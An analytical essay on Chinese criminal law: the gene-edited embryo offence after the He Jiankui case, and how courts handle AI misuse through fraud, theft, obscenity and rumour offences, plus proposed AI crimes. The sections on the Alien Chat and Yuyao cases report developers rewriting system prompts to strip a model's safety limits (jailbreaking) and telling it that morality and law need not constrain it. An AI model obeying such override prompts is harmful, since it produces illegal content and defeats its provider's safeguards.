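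The court found that the team had fabricated information so that doctors unwittingly implanted the edited embryos, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. The doctors were therefore innocent, and the court convicted the people who had deceived them.

The longest sentence available was three years, because Article 336 allows more only if the offender seriously damages a patient's health or causes a death. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* compares this with maximums of 10 years in the United Kingdom and 20 in France for similar conduct.

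The experiment had broken Chinese rules, but those rules carried no criminal penalty of their own. The science and health ministries' 2003 guidelines barred researchers from implanting edited embryos or growing them beyond 14 days. Separate rules on assisted reproduction prohibited altering the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. Sixth Tone's commentary attributes the guidelines' failure partly to their low rank, since local authorities apply ministry documents unevenly, and partly to their age, since they preceded CRISPR by about a decade.

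### From the first draft to the final text

The embryo offence was in Amendment XI from the first reading. The Legislative Affairs Commission drafted the bill and the Council of Chairpersons submitted it, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People’s Republic of China*. The Standing Committee considered it in June, October and December 2020 and adopted it on 26 December. The amendment also dealt with subjects from workplace safety to trade secrets, and its new crimes took effect on 1 March 2021.

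The June draft, described in Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* (2020), covered anyone who implanted edited or cloned embryos into humans or animals "in violation of relevant State regulations", and treated this as a form of illegal medical practice. The law firm saw the draft as an obvious response to the scandal. The draft already set the maximum sentence at seven years.

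This wording did not distinguish human embryos from animal ones, so read literally it could have covered a breeder who put a gene-edited pig embryo into a sow. It also did not specify which State regulations an offender had to violate. Zhou Zhenjie (2021), in *The Draft Amendment (XI) to the Criminal Law of P.R.C*, objected that there were no such regulations on human gene editing, and advised waiting until administrative law was in place. This objection gives little weight to the 2003 ministry guidelines, but they were a weak basis for a crime.

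The second draft, published on 21 October, moved the offence into its own article, 336-1. Covington's *China Releases Draft Criminal Law Amendments* (2020) describes the offence as covering human embryos implanted into humans or animals, and animal embryos implanted into humans. It no longer covered ordinary animal breeding. The adopted article keeps this division and does not refer to State regulations.

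Without that reference, Article 336-1 defines the forbidden act itself, whereas Morrison Foerster had noted that Chinese criminal law on biosecurity usually attaches penalties to breaches of other laws. The article is therefore not one of the blank offences that Zhang Mingkai criticises, and a prosecutor does not need to find another rule that the defendant broke. The drawback is that the article has no exception for a trial that a regulator has approved.

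Covington expected the new article to bring heavier penalties than illegal medical practice. It does in a case like He Jiankui's, where the maximum rises from three years to seven. But if a patient suffers serious injury or dies, illegal medical practice carries the heavier penalty, up to ten years for serious injury and at least ten for a death.

### What the article covers

Article 336-1 applies to anyone, qualified or not. In "serious" circumstances the sentence is up to three years in prison and a fine, and in "especially serious" ones it is three to seven years and a fine. The offence does not require a pregnancy or birth, but the wording alone does not make clear whether a single failed implantation is serious enough to be a crime.

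| Conduct | Position under Article 336-1 |
|---|---|
| Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo into a woman | Covered, if serious |
| Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo into an animal | Covered, if serious |
| Implanting an edited or cloned animal embryo into a woman | Covered, if serious |
| Implanting an edited animal embryo into an animal | Not covered |
| Editing a human embryo for research and then destroying it | Not covered |
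| Editing a patient's blood cells to treat a disease | Not covered |
| Editing sperm or eggs and implanting the resulting embryo | Unclear, because nobody edited the embryo itself |

The code's general rules extend the article a little. Article 22 makes it a crime to create the conditions for committing another crime, so a scientist who edits embryos and books a clinic to implant them could be liable before the appointment, but one who never intends to implant them is not preparing the offence. Article 7 also applies the code to Chinese citizens abroad, who could otherwise avoid the offence by implanting the embryos in a foreign clinic.

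A company that runs a clinic cannot be convicted under Article 336-1, because the article does not extend the offence to entities. But Zhou points to a 2014 interpretation by the Standing Committee that, in such cases, makes the people who organise, plan or carry out the company's act liable as individuals.

### Rules beside the crime

The legislature acted on embryo research before it added the crime. In April 2019, the Standing Committee added a clause on human genes and embryos at the second reading of the draft Civil Code's section on personality rights, according to China Daily's *Civil code will strengthen research ethics* (2020). The clause became Article 1009, which requires medical and scientific work on them to follow the law and State rules, and forbids such work to endanger health, offend ethics or harm the public interest (Xue and Shang, *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing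 World-Wide and Beyond*, 2022). A breach can lead to civil liability.

The Standing Committee adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, between the second and third readings of Amendment XI. The law has a chapter on the safety of biotechnology research, development and use, and requires such work to conform to ethical principles. It was adopted before the embryo offence, as Zhou had advised for the administrative law, but came into force on 15 April 2021, six weeks after the offence did.

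The government drafted more detailed rules. In 2019 the health and science ministries each circulated a draft regulation on biotechnology. The health ministry's draft classed gene editing as high-risk and required government approval before any clinical research, according to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022). A 2024 draft on clinical research with new biomedical technologies put the health authorities in charge nationally and allowed such research only on techniques that earlier studies had shown to be safe and effective.

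The science ministry's 2024 ethics guidelines, *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引* ("Ethics Guidelines for Human Genome Editing Research"), distinguish body cells from the germline. Editing body cells affects only the patient. The guidelines define germline editing to include changes to eggs and sperm as well as to fertilised eggs and embryos, so the definition is broader than the crime and covers the last row of the table.

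These rules are not a single statute. Peng and colleagues contrasted China with the United Kingdom and Germany, which each regulate the subject through one law, and found it unclear which Chinese agency was responsible. They also criticised leaving ethical approval to a committee at the researcher's own institution, because the committee may be unable to judge such an experiment and the researcher can evade it. Three years later Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, still found that the responsibilities of several agencies overlapped.

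### Use and criticism

Prosecutors do not appear to have used Article 336-1. *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li Zhenkang, 2026) reviews the law seven years after the scandal and mentions no prosecution under it. The article could not apply to He Jiankui, whose experiment predated it. The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence against having the offence, because the conduct is so rare that He's was the only known case in the world. Without prosecutions, no court has tested the article's limits.

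Li considers the current provisions vague and slow to keep up with the technology. He expects that evidence from highly specialised experiments will be hard to collect, and worries that heavy reliance on criminal penalties could discourage research. His proposals include clear prohibitions for work on embryos and reproductive cells. Extending a ban to laboratory work would make it harder to evade, but would put ordinary embryo research at risk of prosecution.

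In *人类胚胎基因犯罪刑法规制的检讨与探索* ("Criminal Regulation of Human Embryo Gene Crime"), Li Fenjing of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law objects to treating implantation as illegal medical practice, though her criticism fits the June draft better than the adopted article. She would punish only germline editing that has no medical purpose and seriously harms society, under a new offence of illegal human embryo experiments. This test could exempt He Jiankui, whose work prompted the law, because he said he was protecting children from HIV.

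In *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos* (2022), Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University argues that the crime protects the orderly management of medicine and health. Ye rejects the human gene pool as the protected interest because it is too abstract and a few edited births would not damage it. On this view, the crime is aimed at designing babies, and medical experiments should remain possible under strict supervision because the technique could never otherwise become safe enough to use. The provision's place in the code, next to illegal medical practice in the section on public health, supports this reading.

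### What made a narrow offence possible

Implantation is a distinct physical act, which a legislature can describe in a sentence without deciding how much editing is too much. It can also leave strong evidence, because investigators can test the child's DNA. But it can be hard to detect. The doctors who implanted He Jiankui's edited embryos did not know the embryos had been edited, and the world learned of the births because He announced them.

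The people responsible are also fairly easy to identify. An experiment like this needs embryologists, a laboratory, a fertility clinic and willing patients, so investigators have few suspects and several witnesses. The doctors who were deceived into implanting the embryos would not be guilty under the new article, which requires intent. A court would have to treat the people who deceived them as having implanted the embryos, as the Shenzhen court in effect did.

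The drafters did not have to argue over whether the act was wrong, because specialists agreed that it was. Scientists had denounced the experiment, and China's guidelines had forbidden it since 2003. The wider public was less engaged. In Li Zhenkang's survey of 1,080 people, the share who had heard of the affair rose from 12% in the least educated group to 44% in the most educated.

Ye reports that bioethicists agree nobody should use germline editing on patients while the risks are so uncertain, but still disagree over whether it is wrong in itself. Ye therefore regards the crime as temporary, to be dropped once the technique is safe and there is a consensus for using it. In 1998 Wang Hanbin also expected the foreign-exchange crime to be temporary, and kept it out of the code for that reason. The embryo offence is in the code with no end date, so only another vote can remove it.

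## AI misuse tried under existing Chinese offences

No article of the Criminal Law mentions AI, so Chinese courts convict people who misuse it under the articles on fraud, theft and obscene material. Fraud and theft are defined by taking someone's property, and the method hardly matters. Other articles cover narrower acts or set extra conditions, so they fit AI misuse less well. Some harmful conduct seems to match no article.

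| Conduct | Nearest article | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice to obtain money | 266, fraud | Full |
| Animating a face to empty an account | 264, theft | Full |
| Selling access to a model set up to produce obscene material | 363, making or disseminating obscene articles for profit | Awkward, because the user's request sets off each output |
| Failing to filter a general-purpose model | 286-1, refusing security duties | Awkward, because a regulator must first issue an order |
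| Posting AI-made false news | 291-1, false alarms; 293, creating disturbances | Awkward, because the subject and the disorder both have to qualify |
| Making a sexual deepfake and keeping it | 363, 364 and 246 | Probably missed without profit, spreading or publicity |
| Misusing face data that one lawfully holds | 253-1, personal information | Probably missed, because the article does not mention use |

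### Fraud and theft

In late April 2025, a man surnamed Wu visited old people living alone in Huangshi, Hubei, and connected them by voice call to a fraudster who used AI to imitate the victim's grandson. Three people handed over 60,000 yuan in cash, of which Wu earned 1,700. The local court convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to two years and one month in prison and a fine, as 陈 (2026) reports in *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生* ("Crimes Committed with AI Occur from Time to Time"). The Supreme People's Court published the case in February 2026 as a model for other courts.

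Article 266 punishes anyone who defrauds others of a relatively large amount, without specifying the method. Prosecutors had to show that the victims paid because they believed a lie and that Wu knowingly took part, but not what software produced the voice. Telecom fraud of 30,000 yuan or more normally carries three to ten years in prison, so Wu's sentence was reduced, probably because he was an accessory.

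In February 2025, a student in Hunan bought a technique for turning a photograph of a face into a video that passed a payment app's identity check. He used it to take more than 50,000 yuan from three people's bank cards. A court in Changsha, the provincial capital, convicted him of theft, sentenced him to one year and ten months in prison, and fined him.

The student was charged with theft rather than fraud, probably because he deceived no person. Software checked the face, and the owners of the money knew nothing. The court could also have considered Article 196, which punishes the fraudulent use of another person's credit card. In 2004 the Standing Committee interpreted "credit card" to include any bank payment card. Without an AI offence, the court therefore had two existing crimes to choose from, and the student was guilty under either. Prosecutors could try charging whoever sold him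 the technique with the network offences.

### The Alien Chat case

Existing offences have been harder to apply to obscene material. In May 2023 two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, built Alien Chat, an app that let users talk to AI companions. It ran on a language model from abroad and opened to the public that June. By the time police arrested the two in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan.

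According to Zhang's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (2026), investigators sampled 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene. At least one such chat was found for 141 of the 150 users.

Much of the case concerned the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types. The prompts allowed explicit sexual content and told the model that morality, ethics and law need not constrain it. The trial court, in Shanghai's Xuhui district, treated this as proof of intent. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court also found the model would not have kept producing obscene text if the developers had not repeatedly rewritten the prompts. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, replied that his client only wanted livelier and more emotional conversation.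 He also argued that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic answers anyway, and asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts always produced such answers.

The authorities could not settle on an offence in Wang's case. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* ("Appeal Judgment in China's First Case of an AI Developer Jailed over Pornography") (刘, 2026) lists the changes.

| Stage | Offence |
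|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Making obscene articles for profit |
| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Making and disseminating, plus illegal use of networks |
| Police hand over the file | Making, plus illegal use of networks |
| Prosecutors indict him | Disseminating |
| Trial court, September 2025 | Making |
| Appeal court, December 2026 | Making and disseminating |

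Wang received four years in prison and Li one and a half. Both appealed. Shanghai's First Intermediate People's Court heard the appeals on 14 January 2026, adjourned to consider expert evidence, and sat again on 21 May. In its final judgment on 3 December, it changed the name of the offence and left both sentences unchanged.

Changing the name of the offence could not by itself alter the penalty, because Article 363 sets one scale of punishment for making, copying, publishing, selling and disseminating obscene articles for profit. Courts name the offence after whichever of these acts they find proved.

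### Who makes what a model writes

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that developers supply a tool and at most help users generate pornography, and he questioned punishing them for helping when the users face no charges, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

A user who generates an obscene story for his own reading does not act for profit, so Article 363 of the Criminal Law does not apply to him. Article 364, which covers dissemination without profit, does not apply either, because he shows the story to nobody. Since the user commits no crime, Alien Chat's developers cannot be his accomplices. Nor can they be guilty of assisting network crime, which also requires a crime by someone else. They could be guilty of an obscenity offence only if they themselves made or disseminated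 obscene material.

The trial court found that the developers were makers. It relied partly on the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which hold service providers responsible as content producers. The measures are reasonable evidence of what a careful provider should have done, and the court also used them that way, finding that the developers knew of the rules but never carried out a security assessment or registered the service. They are a weaker basis for deciding what "making" means in the criminal code, because they are rules issued by regulators and only a statute can define a crime.

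法治日报's *"训练"AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) ("Developers Sentenced for 'Training' an AI Model to Output Obscene Images for Profit") describes a case in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, sentenced six people over a pornographic chatbot. A former game-company programmer surnamed Zheng came across a foreign chatbot of this kind in July 2024 and recruited five others to build a similar one. They rewrote system prompts to defeat a base model's safety limits (jailbreaking), wrote characters that steered conversations towards sex, and sold images for credits. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025, and police had arrested all six by September. By then it had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 moving ones, and taken about 170,000 yuan. The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of the six appealed.

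The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, explained that "making" an obscene article means expressing ideas or feelings in it by conceiving, designing or arranging it. The defendants argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had directly caused the output because they had substantial control over it.

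This reasoning would not cover a company that leaves its model's filters in place and whose users get round them on their own. The trial judgment in Alien Chat may go further. *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly", January 2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, cites press reports that the court equated generating with making and held the developers responsible because they *lacked* substantial control over the model. On that view, an ordinary provider whose filters failed could also be a maker, at least if it profited and knew what was happening.

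The Shanghai appeal court's use of "dissemination" is harder to interpret. The trial court had accepted that private chats lacked the features of dissemination, though it stressed their social harm. Zhou argued that nobody shared the chats and that users had steered them toward obscene content. The first reports of the appeal judgment came through the defendants' relatives and Zhou, and gave no reasons for adding "dissemination". The judges may have thought that sending obscene text to thousands of subscribers is dissemination even if no two of them receive the same text. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer whom Cao quotes, had similarly argued that the chats may look private but the model and platform behind them are public.

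Quantity thresholds have also caused trouble. A 2004 judicial interpretation, written for pornographic websites, sets the scale for Article 363. The crime starts at 200 pictures or written pieces, with sentences of three to ten years from 1,000 and ten years to life from 5,000. Fees of 250,000 yuan also bring the highest range. Alien Chat's income was more than 14 times that figure. In Yuyao, examiners found more than 9,000 obscene pictures in a sample of 12,500. Yet nobody in either case received more than four years.

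Zhu said that courts should distinguish mass production from generation on request, and public circulation from closed exchanges. They should also discount totals that are high only because a model makes images so easily. In 2017 the Supreme People's Court and the procuratorate had already told courts not to rely on the number of files alone in cloud-storage cases. Both AI judgments are sensible on this point, but a defendant cannot work out the likely sentence from the published scale.

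Courts have been more lenient with providers that make mistakes. In a civil case, a user surnamed Liang sued an AI company for 9,999 yuan after its chatbot invented a university campus and promised to compensate him if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, finding that the company was not at fault and that the chatbot's promise did not bind it. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the NPC in March 2026 that courts had allowed a "margin for error" in innovation, and cited a case with the same reasoning (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

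### Rumours and the police

Police handle much AI-made false news without going to court. In June 2026 police in Shanxi publicised five cases, which the June issue of Merits & Tree's digest summarises. One man made up an explosion at the factory where he worked, with a video. Two people made up fatal road accidents, one of them by pasting a link into an AI writing tool. Another falsely reported a fire at a stadium in Taiyuan. The fifth sold goods using an AI double of Cheng Li-wun, the leader of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, while she was visiting the mainland. The Ministry of Public Security publicised a similar case from Guangxi, in which a man advertised his business with a fake interview of someone in police uniform. All six people received administrative penalties.

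Since Amendment IX extended it in 2015, Article 291-1 has punished people who invent and spread false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police matters, if they seriously disrupt social order. The explosion, the crashes and the fire could qualify as dangers or disasters, but the double of a politician does not, and the police advertisement is doubtful. The police cited a bad influence on the public in four of the six cases, and only attention or reposts in the two about road accidents. Both fall well short of serious disruption. The posters' conduct therefore stayed below the threshold for a crime, but the police can still detain a person without trial for up to ten days for spreading rumours.

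The national figures mix criminal and administrative cases. Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, announced that police had investigated more than 170 cases of AI-made rumours in the first half of 2026 and dealt with over 190 people, according to China Daily's *Efforts ramped up against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). The Chinese verb for "dealt with" in the 央视新闻 report, *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (2026), is *chachu*, which covers both prosecution and administrative penalties. Since there was barely more than one person per case, most of these people probably acted alone.

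| Figure | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 77,000 people prosecuted for crimes committed via the internet | First half of 2026 | Criminal, with or without AI |
| 4,739 people prosecuted over data security breaches in fields such as AI and e-commerce | 2025 | Criminal, only partly about AI |
| More than 170 AI-rumour cases and 190 people | First half of 2026 | Criminal and administrative together |
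| More than 600 inspections of AI services, and over 30 warnings, correction orders, shutdowns or similar actions | First half of 2026 | Administrative |
| More than 14,000 AI products dealt with and 6 million items removed | First phase of a 2026 campaign | Administrative |

China Daily's *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance* (2026) gives the total for internet crime, and the July issue of Merits & Tree's digest covers the cyberspace regulator's campaign. None of these figures shows how many people China prosecutes for misusing AI. Prosecutors usually count by offence, so the Huangshi case is counted as fraud and the Changsha case as theft. An AI-specific offence would at least make the conduct easier to count.

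### Conduct the articles may miss

A man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague and keeps it on his phone has probably committed no crime. The obscenity offences cover making such material for profit or disseminating it, and he has done neither. Article 246, on insult and defamation, requires a public insult or a false story that reaches others. Article 237, on indecency, requires force, coercion or similar treatment of the victim, and the colleague may not know the image exists. The image may also not be legally obscene, since Article 367 requires a concrete depiction of sexual acts or the explicit promotion of pornography, and a plain nude might not meet either test.

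Someone who makes obscene images of another person with AI, but neither sells nor posts them, can still face legal consequences. The police can detain a person for up to 15 days for making obscene items, without having to prove profit, and the Civil Code forbids using technology to forge someone's likeness in violation of their rights. Selling the images falls under Article 363 of the Criminal Law, as in the Yuyao case, and posting them can be charged under the articles on dissemination and insult. The gap in the criminal law is therefore limited to making the images, and its importance depends on whether the harm begins then or only when other people see them.

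Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law punishes selling, providing or illegally obtaining personal information in serious circumstances. The Supreme People's Court confirmed in a guiding case published in 2022 that faces count as personal information. But the article does not list use as an offence. A gym that lawfully records its members' faces to open the door, and later uses them to train a face-swapping model, has not sold the data, provided it to anyone or obtained it illegally. Regulators could fine the gym under the Personal Information Protection Law.

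Using another person's face to pass an identity check may also fall outside the code if no money is taken. Article 280-1 punishes the use of forged or stolen identity documents and lists identity cards, passports, social security cards and driving licences as examples, but a face is not a document. A court could easily convict the Changsha student because he emptied accounts, but if he had used the same video only to register an account in someone else's name, prosecutors would have had to look for another offence.

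### How far a word can stretch

Chinese lawyers distinguish between reading a word broadly, which the legality principle allows, and applying an article to conduct merely similar to what it covers, which the principle has forbidden since 1997. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply. Zhu defended the Yuyao judgment, arguing that criminal law should adapt to a shift from human creation to AI generation. An opponent could answer that adapting the code is the legislature's job.

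On these facts, "making" can cover what both sets of developers did. They wrote instructions that invited explicit content and charged for access to it. They could hardly have been surprised that the result was illegal, so they had the advance notice that Gao wanted the legality principle to guarantee.

The treatment of online rumours is a worse example. Article 293, one of the successors to the old crime of hooliganism, punishes causing a commotion in a public place that seriously disrupts order in that place. In 2013 the court and the procuratorate applied it to false information spread online. Their interpretation requires serious disruption of "public order" and leaves out the word "place". This made it easier to apply the article to websites, but it removed a condition that the legislature had written. Prosecutors could use Article 293 against AI-made rumours outside the four subjects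 in Article 291-1.

Reading an article broadly can also remove a safeguard found elsewhere in the code. The platform offence in Article 286-1 does not apply to a provider that obeys the regulator's order, whereas Article 363 requires no warning. Zhou argued that the authorities should have used warnings or correction orders against a new business that had not built the underlying model. That argument is weak for someone who wrote the prompts in Alien Chat, but strong for a provider whose only fault is poor filtering. The Beijing News reported that developers have since lengthened their lists of blocked words and asked users to test their filters. The authorities may have wanted some of that caution.

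Scholars at a criminal-law conference in Beijing in June 2026 mostly saw no need for a major revision. 陈 quotes Chen Jingchun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, who thinks existing law can deal with new methods such as data poisoning (planting false or harmful material in a model's training data). But he would strictly limit broad readings of the law, so that criminal law does not overreact to technical risk.

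Chen Wei of Southwest University of Political Science and Law is more confident that the criminal code already covers everyone involved. He would divide responsibility by each party's causal contribution. He puts developers first because they control the algorithm and training data, and would hold them liable for serious harm if they neglected to register algorithms, check data or protect their systems. Platforms that neglect supervision would normally be liable for negligence, with lighter sentences. Users would be liable for everything a model does on fixed instructions, but only for what they could foresee if they let it act by itself.

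This division of blame is sensible, but China's Criminal Law supports only part of it. No article makes it a crime to train or supervise an AI model carelessly, so courts can convict a careless developer only if the resulting harm falls under an existing negligence offence, such as causing death. For other harms, they would need proof of intent or a new article.

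## Chinese proposals for AI offences and the planned AI Law

Chinese courts can convict most people who misuse AI, but the existing articles of the criminal code don't cover some conduct, such as misusing face data that a company holds lawfully. Scholars, police officers and prosecutors have suggested remedies, from adding a few words to one article to creating new crimes. Others would leave the code unchanged for now. None of these proposals appears to have become a bill by early December 2026, and China still has no AI Law.

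### Adding "technical advantage" to market manipulation

The most precise proposal comes from Liu Xianquan (2026) of East China University of Political Science and Law, in *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制* ("Criminal Regulation of Trading That Abuses Technical Advantages in the AI Era"). It concerns Article 182, on manipulating the securities and futures markets, which lists six methods and a catch-all for "other methods". The first item covers people who use an advantage in money, holdings or information to trade jointly or continuously. Liu would add an advantage in technology, meaning software, including AI, that predicts prices better or trades faster than other investors can. To show how large this advantage can be, he cites the American trading firm Virtu, which lost money on one of 1,238 trading days between 2009 and 2013.

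Some Chinese scholars regard manipulation as a kind of fraud, and on that view a trader who is merely faster than others has done nothing wrong. Liu regards manipulation as the abuse of a dominant position. The first item in the existing provision supports Liu's view, because a trader can buy heavily enough to move a price without deceiving anyone.

Liu's model is China's handling of spoofing, the practice of placing many orders and then cancelling them so that other investors see demand that does not exist. In China's first criminal case about high-frequency trading, which reached a Shanghai court in 2016, the judges convicted the company Yishidun and three people of manipulating the futures market. Article 182 did not yet mention spoofing, so they relied on its catch-all clause. A judicial interpretation expressly placed spoofing under that clause in July 2019, and Amendment XI listed it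 as a separate item in 2020. Liu wants courts to treat other technical abuses the same way, using the catch-all clause until the legislature amends the article.

He also points to a mismatch between two laws. The Securities Law, as revised in 2019, bans automated trading that endangers an exchange's systems or disrupts normal trading, and regulators can penalise it. Article 182 names only spoofing among these techniques. Prosecutors can prosecute the worst cases only under its catch-all clause, which judges in different places may interpret differently.

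### What the added words would change

With Liu's change, the first item of Article 182 would read roughly: acting alone or in concert, concentrating an advantage in funds, shares or positions, or using an advantage in information *or technology*, to buy and sell jointly or continuously. The rest of the article would stay the same, including the requirements that the person manipulate the market, affect prices or trading volume, and do so in serious circumstances.

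| Conduct | Today | With "or technology" added |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Named in its own item | No change |
| Trading fast to start a price movement that other people's software then follows | Catch-all, in Liu's view | First item |
| Using fast trades to distort the closing price | Catch-all, in Liu's view | First item |
| Jamming an exchange with orders that nobody intends to complete | Catch-all, in Liu's view | Doubtful, because the item requires buying and selling |
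| Placing small test orders to see how the market reacts | Free | Free |
| Several funds selling at once because their models are similar | Free | Free, if they did not act in concert |
| A large fund building up a holding in stages by computer | Free | Probably free, but within the literal words about technology |

Liu does not intend the change to widen the crime. It would mainly name conduct that courts can already punish, so that traders have clearer notice. It would probably also bring more convictions, since some judges presumably hesitate to imprison people under the words "other methods".

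The wording is a poor fit for jamming, the practice Liu discusses at most length. In jamming, a trader places orders without wanting to complete them, then profits from ordinary trades while others act on wrong information. A court could treat those trades as the crime, but it would have to stretch the item to cover the jamming itself, and might prefer to go back to the catch-all.

The other weakness is that the text omits Liu's own safeguards. He would exclude test orders and the large fund by requiring that a trader both seriously violated the principles of openness, fairness and impartiality and abused a dominant position to control the market. Unless the drafters wrote these conditions into Article 182, they would depend on judges and interpretations. The false-invoice offence had the same fault, and courts disagreed about its missing condition for decades.

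Ordinary investors would face a small risk. Suppose an office worker called Tang subscribes to an AI app that trades shares for her all day. She trades continuously and has a technical advantage over people who trade by hand, but she commits no crime, because her savings are too small to move a share price and she does not intend to manipulate the market. If the app's maker steers 20,000 subscribers into one thinly traded share at the same moment, however, their combined trades can move the price. The maker would then be liable, while Tang would be liable only if she knew of the plan. This condition might protect her less than it seems to, because courts in the bank-card cases have inferred knowledge from very little evidence.

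Proving intent is also hard when software makes the trades. Liu proposes a two-step test. Investigators would first search trading data for behaviour far outside the normal pattern. They would then check whether the algorithm has functions designed to disturb the market, whether its settings exceed what a firm needs to limit its own risk, and whether people can intervene. A program built to send misleading signals would be enough to establish intent.

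This test suits software that people wrote line by line. It works less well if a model learned by itself that bursts of orders move prices, because investigators would find no such function. An operator who didn't know what the model was doing would lack intent, and Article 182 does not cover negligence. An operator who noticed the pattern in the firm's records and kept the system running would be much easier to convict.

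### Adding "illegal use" to the personal-information offence

In *人工智能时代深度伪造行为的刑法规制* ("Criminal Regulation of Deepfakes in the AI Era", 2026), Liu proposes adding "illegal use" to Article 253-1, which now covers selling, providing and illegally obtaining personal information. He would also revise the judicial interpretation to address biometric data, with a strict threshold.

The change would cover a gym that lawfully records its members' faces and later uses them to train a face-swapping model. Today regulators and the police can impose only administrative penalties on such a business. In September 2025 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau found that a supplier of AI training data had processed faces and other sensitive biometric data without the required assessment, and local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the fault, according to Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*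 (2026) ("How Should Legislation Help Solve the Problems of AI Governance?").

"Use" is broader than "sell". A student who puts a friend's face into a film clip as a joke is using the friend's personal information, perhaps without asking. The student would probably not be prosecuted, because Article 253-1 requires serious circumstances and its main offence also requires a breach of State regulations, while the Personal Information Protection Law does not apply to individuals who handle data for personal or family affairs. But the same exemption might protect a man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. Liu's change would therefore close the gap for businesses more reliably than for private deepfakes.

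Liu is more cautious about people who spread deepfakes. He would treat spreading sexual deepfakes as defamation rather than forcible indecency. He would not punish people who act only with indirect intent, meaning they foresee the harm and accept it without wanting it. Chinese law normally counts that as intent, so this exemption would matter to people who forward a video carelessly.

### A general AI crime and an AI accident crime

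Some Chinese writers go further and propose a general crime of abusing AI or a crime of causing an AI accident. Neither appears to have a settled definition.

*Criminal Law Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Abuse* (2025) lists deepfake fraud, market manipulation and hacking among the main abuses, and recommends improving the design of the offences in the code. All three are already crimes without AI. A general AI-abuse offence would add something only if it covered conduct before the fraud or hacking began, as Article 287-1 does for people who set up websites for crime. Its drafters would also have to define AI and abuse. Defining abuse as using AI for a crime would duplicate existing offences, while defining it as breaking the rules on AI would create a blank offence, whose scope regulators could change by changing those rules.

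Zhong Ruiyou (2026), chief prosecutor of the city of Jinhua in Zhejiang, comes closer to describing an accident offence in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行* ("Let AI Do Good on the Track of the Rule of Law"). He complains that the code lacks offences aimed at AI, but does not think every misuse needs one. In 2025 a Beijing court convicted four people of the existing offence of copyright infringement for using AI to make and sell infringing pictures. None of them had any training in art, and they had earned more than 270,000 yuan in four months.

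Zhong is more worried about invented facts. In another Beijing case a lawyer asked an AI system for similar judgments and copied two of its answers into a court submission. The judgments did not exist, and the court reprimanded the lawyer severely. Zhong would impose liability for negligence when four things come together:

- a person has a duty to check what an AI system produces
- the person carelessly fails to check it
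- the output is false
- serious harm follows

Lawyers, doctors and journalists would have to meet a higher standard than other users. The Beijing lawyer would probably still escape prosecution, because the court noticed the error.

The code punishes carelessness only in certain articles. Article 335 already covers a doctor whose gross neglect kills a patient, whether or not the doctor relied on AI. No general article covers careless advice that ruins somebody financially, so that part of Zhong's proposal would require amending the code.

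Article 134, on accidents at work, punishes people who break safety rules in production or operations and thereby cause deaths or other serious results. A similar offence for careless AI developers would first require rules on how to build and test AI systems, because otherwise a court could not say what the developer should have done. Those rules could come from an AI Law or from regulations.

Zhong also wants the law to set out a principle for presuming fault. Prosecutors would welcome that, since they rarely have direct evidence of what a developer knew. But courts and police stretched the rules on knowledge in the offence of assisting network crime, which is a strong reason to doubt the proposal.

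### Police support and scholarly caution

The Beijing police support creating new crimes and passing a dedicated AI statute. *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* ("Research on Artificial Intelligence Crime and China's Countermeasures"), a 2025 paper by Gao Jianxin, a deputy head of the force, with Sun Jinping, Cai Yukun and colleagues, proposes rules on the responsibility of developers, providers and users. Where criminal law covers a harm badly or not at all, the paper suggests revising judicial interpretations, adjusting the elements of existing crimes or creating new offences, but it does not name any particular offence.

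Their most interesting finding is that AI could play a part in 214, or 20%, of the 1,071 main categories that police use to classify cases. This shows where criminals might use AI, but not how often they do. It also supports adjusting existing offences more than creating an AI crime, because the categories come from laws and regulations that already cover the conduct.

Gao and colleagues also expected that AI systems might one day commit crimes by themselves, though in early 2025 they thought this had not yet happened. The criminal-law scholars whom 陈 quotes do not support prosecuting AI itself. Wang Zhixiang of Beijing Normal University thinks AI cannot form a free will and so cannot bear criminal responsibility. Chen Wei thinks responsibility must always ultimately fall on people or organisations.

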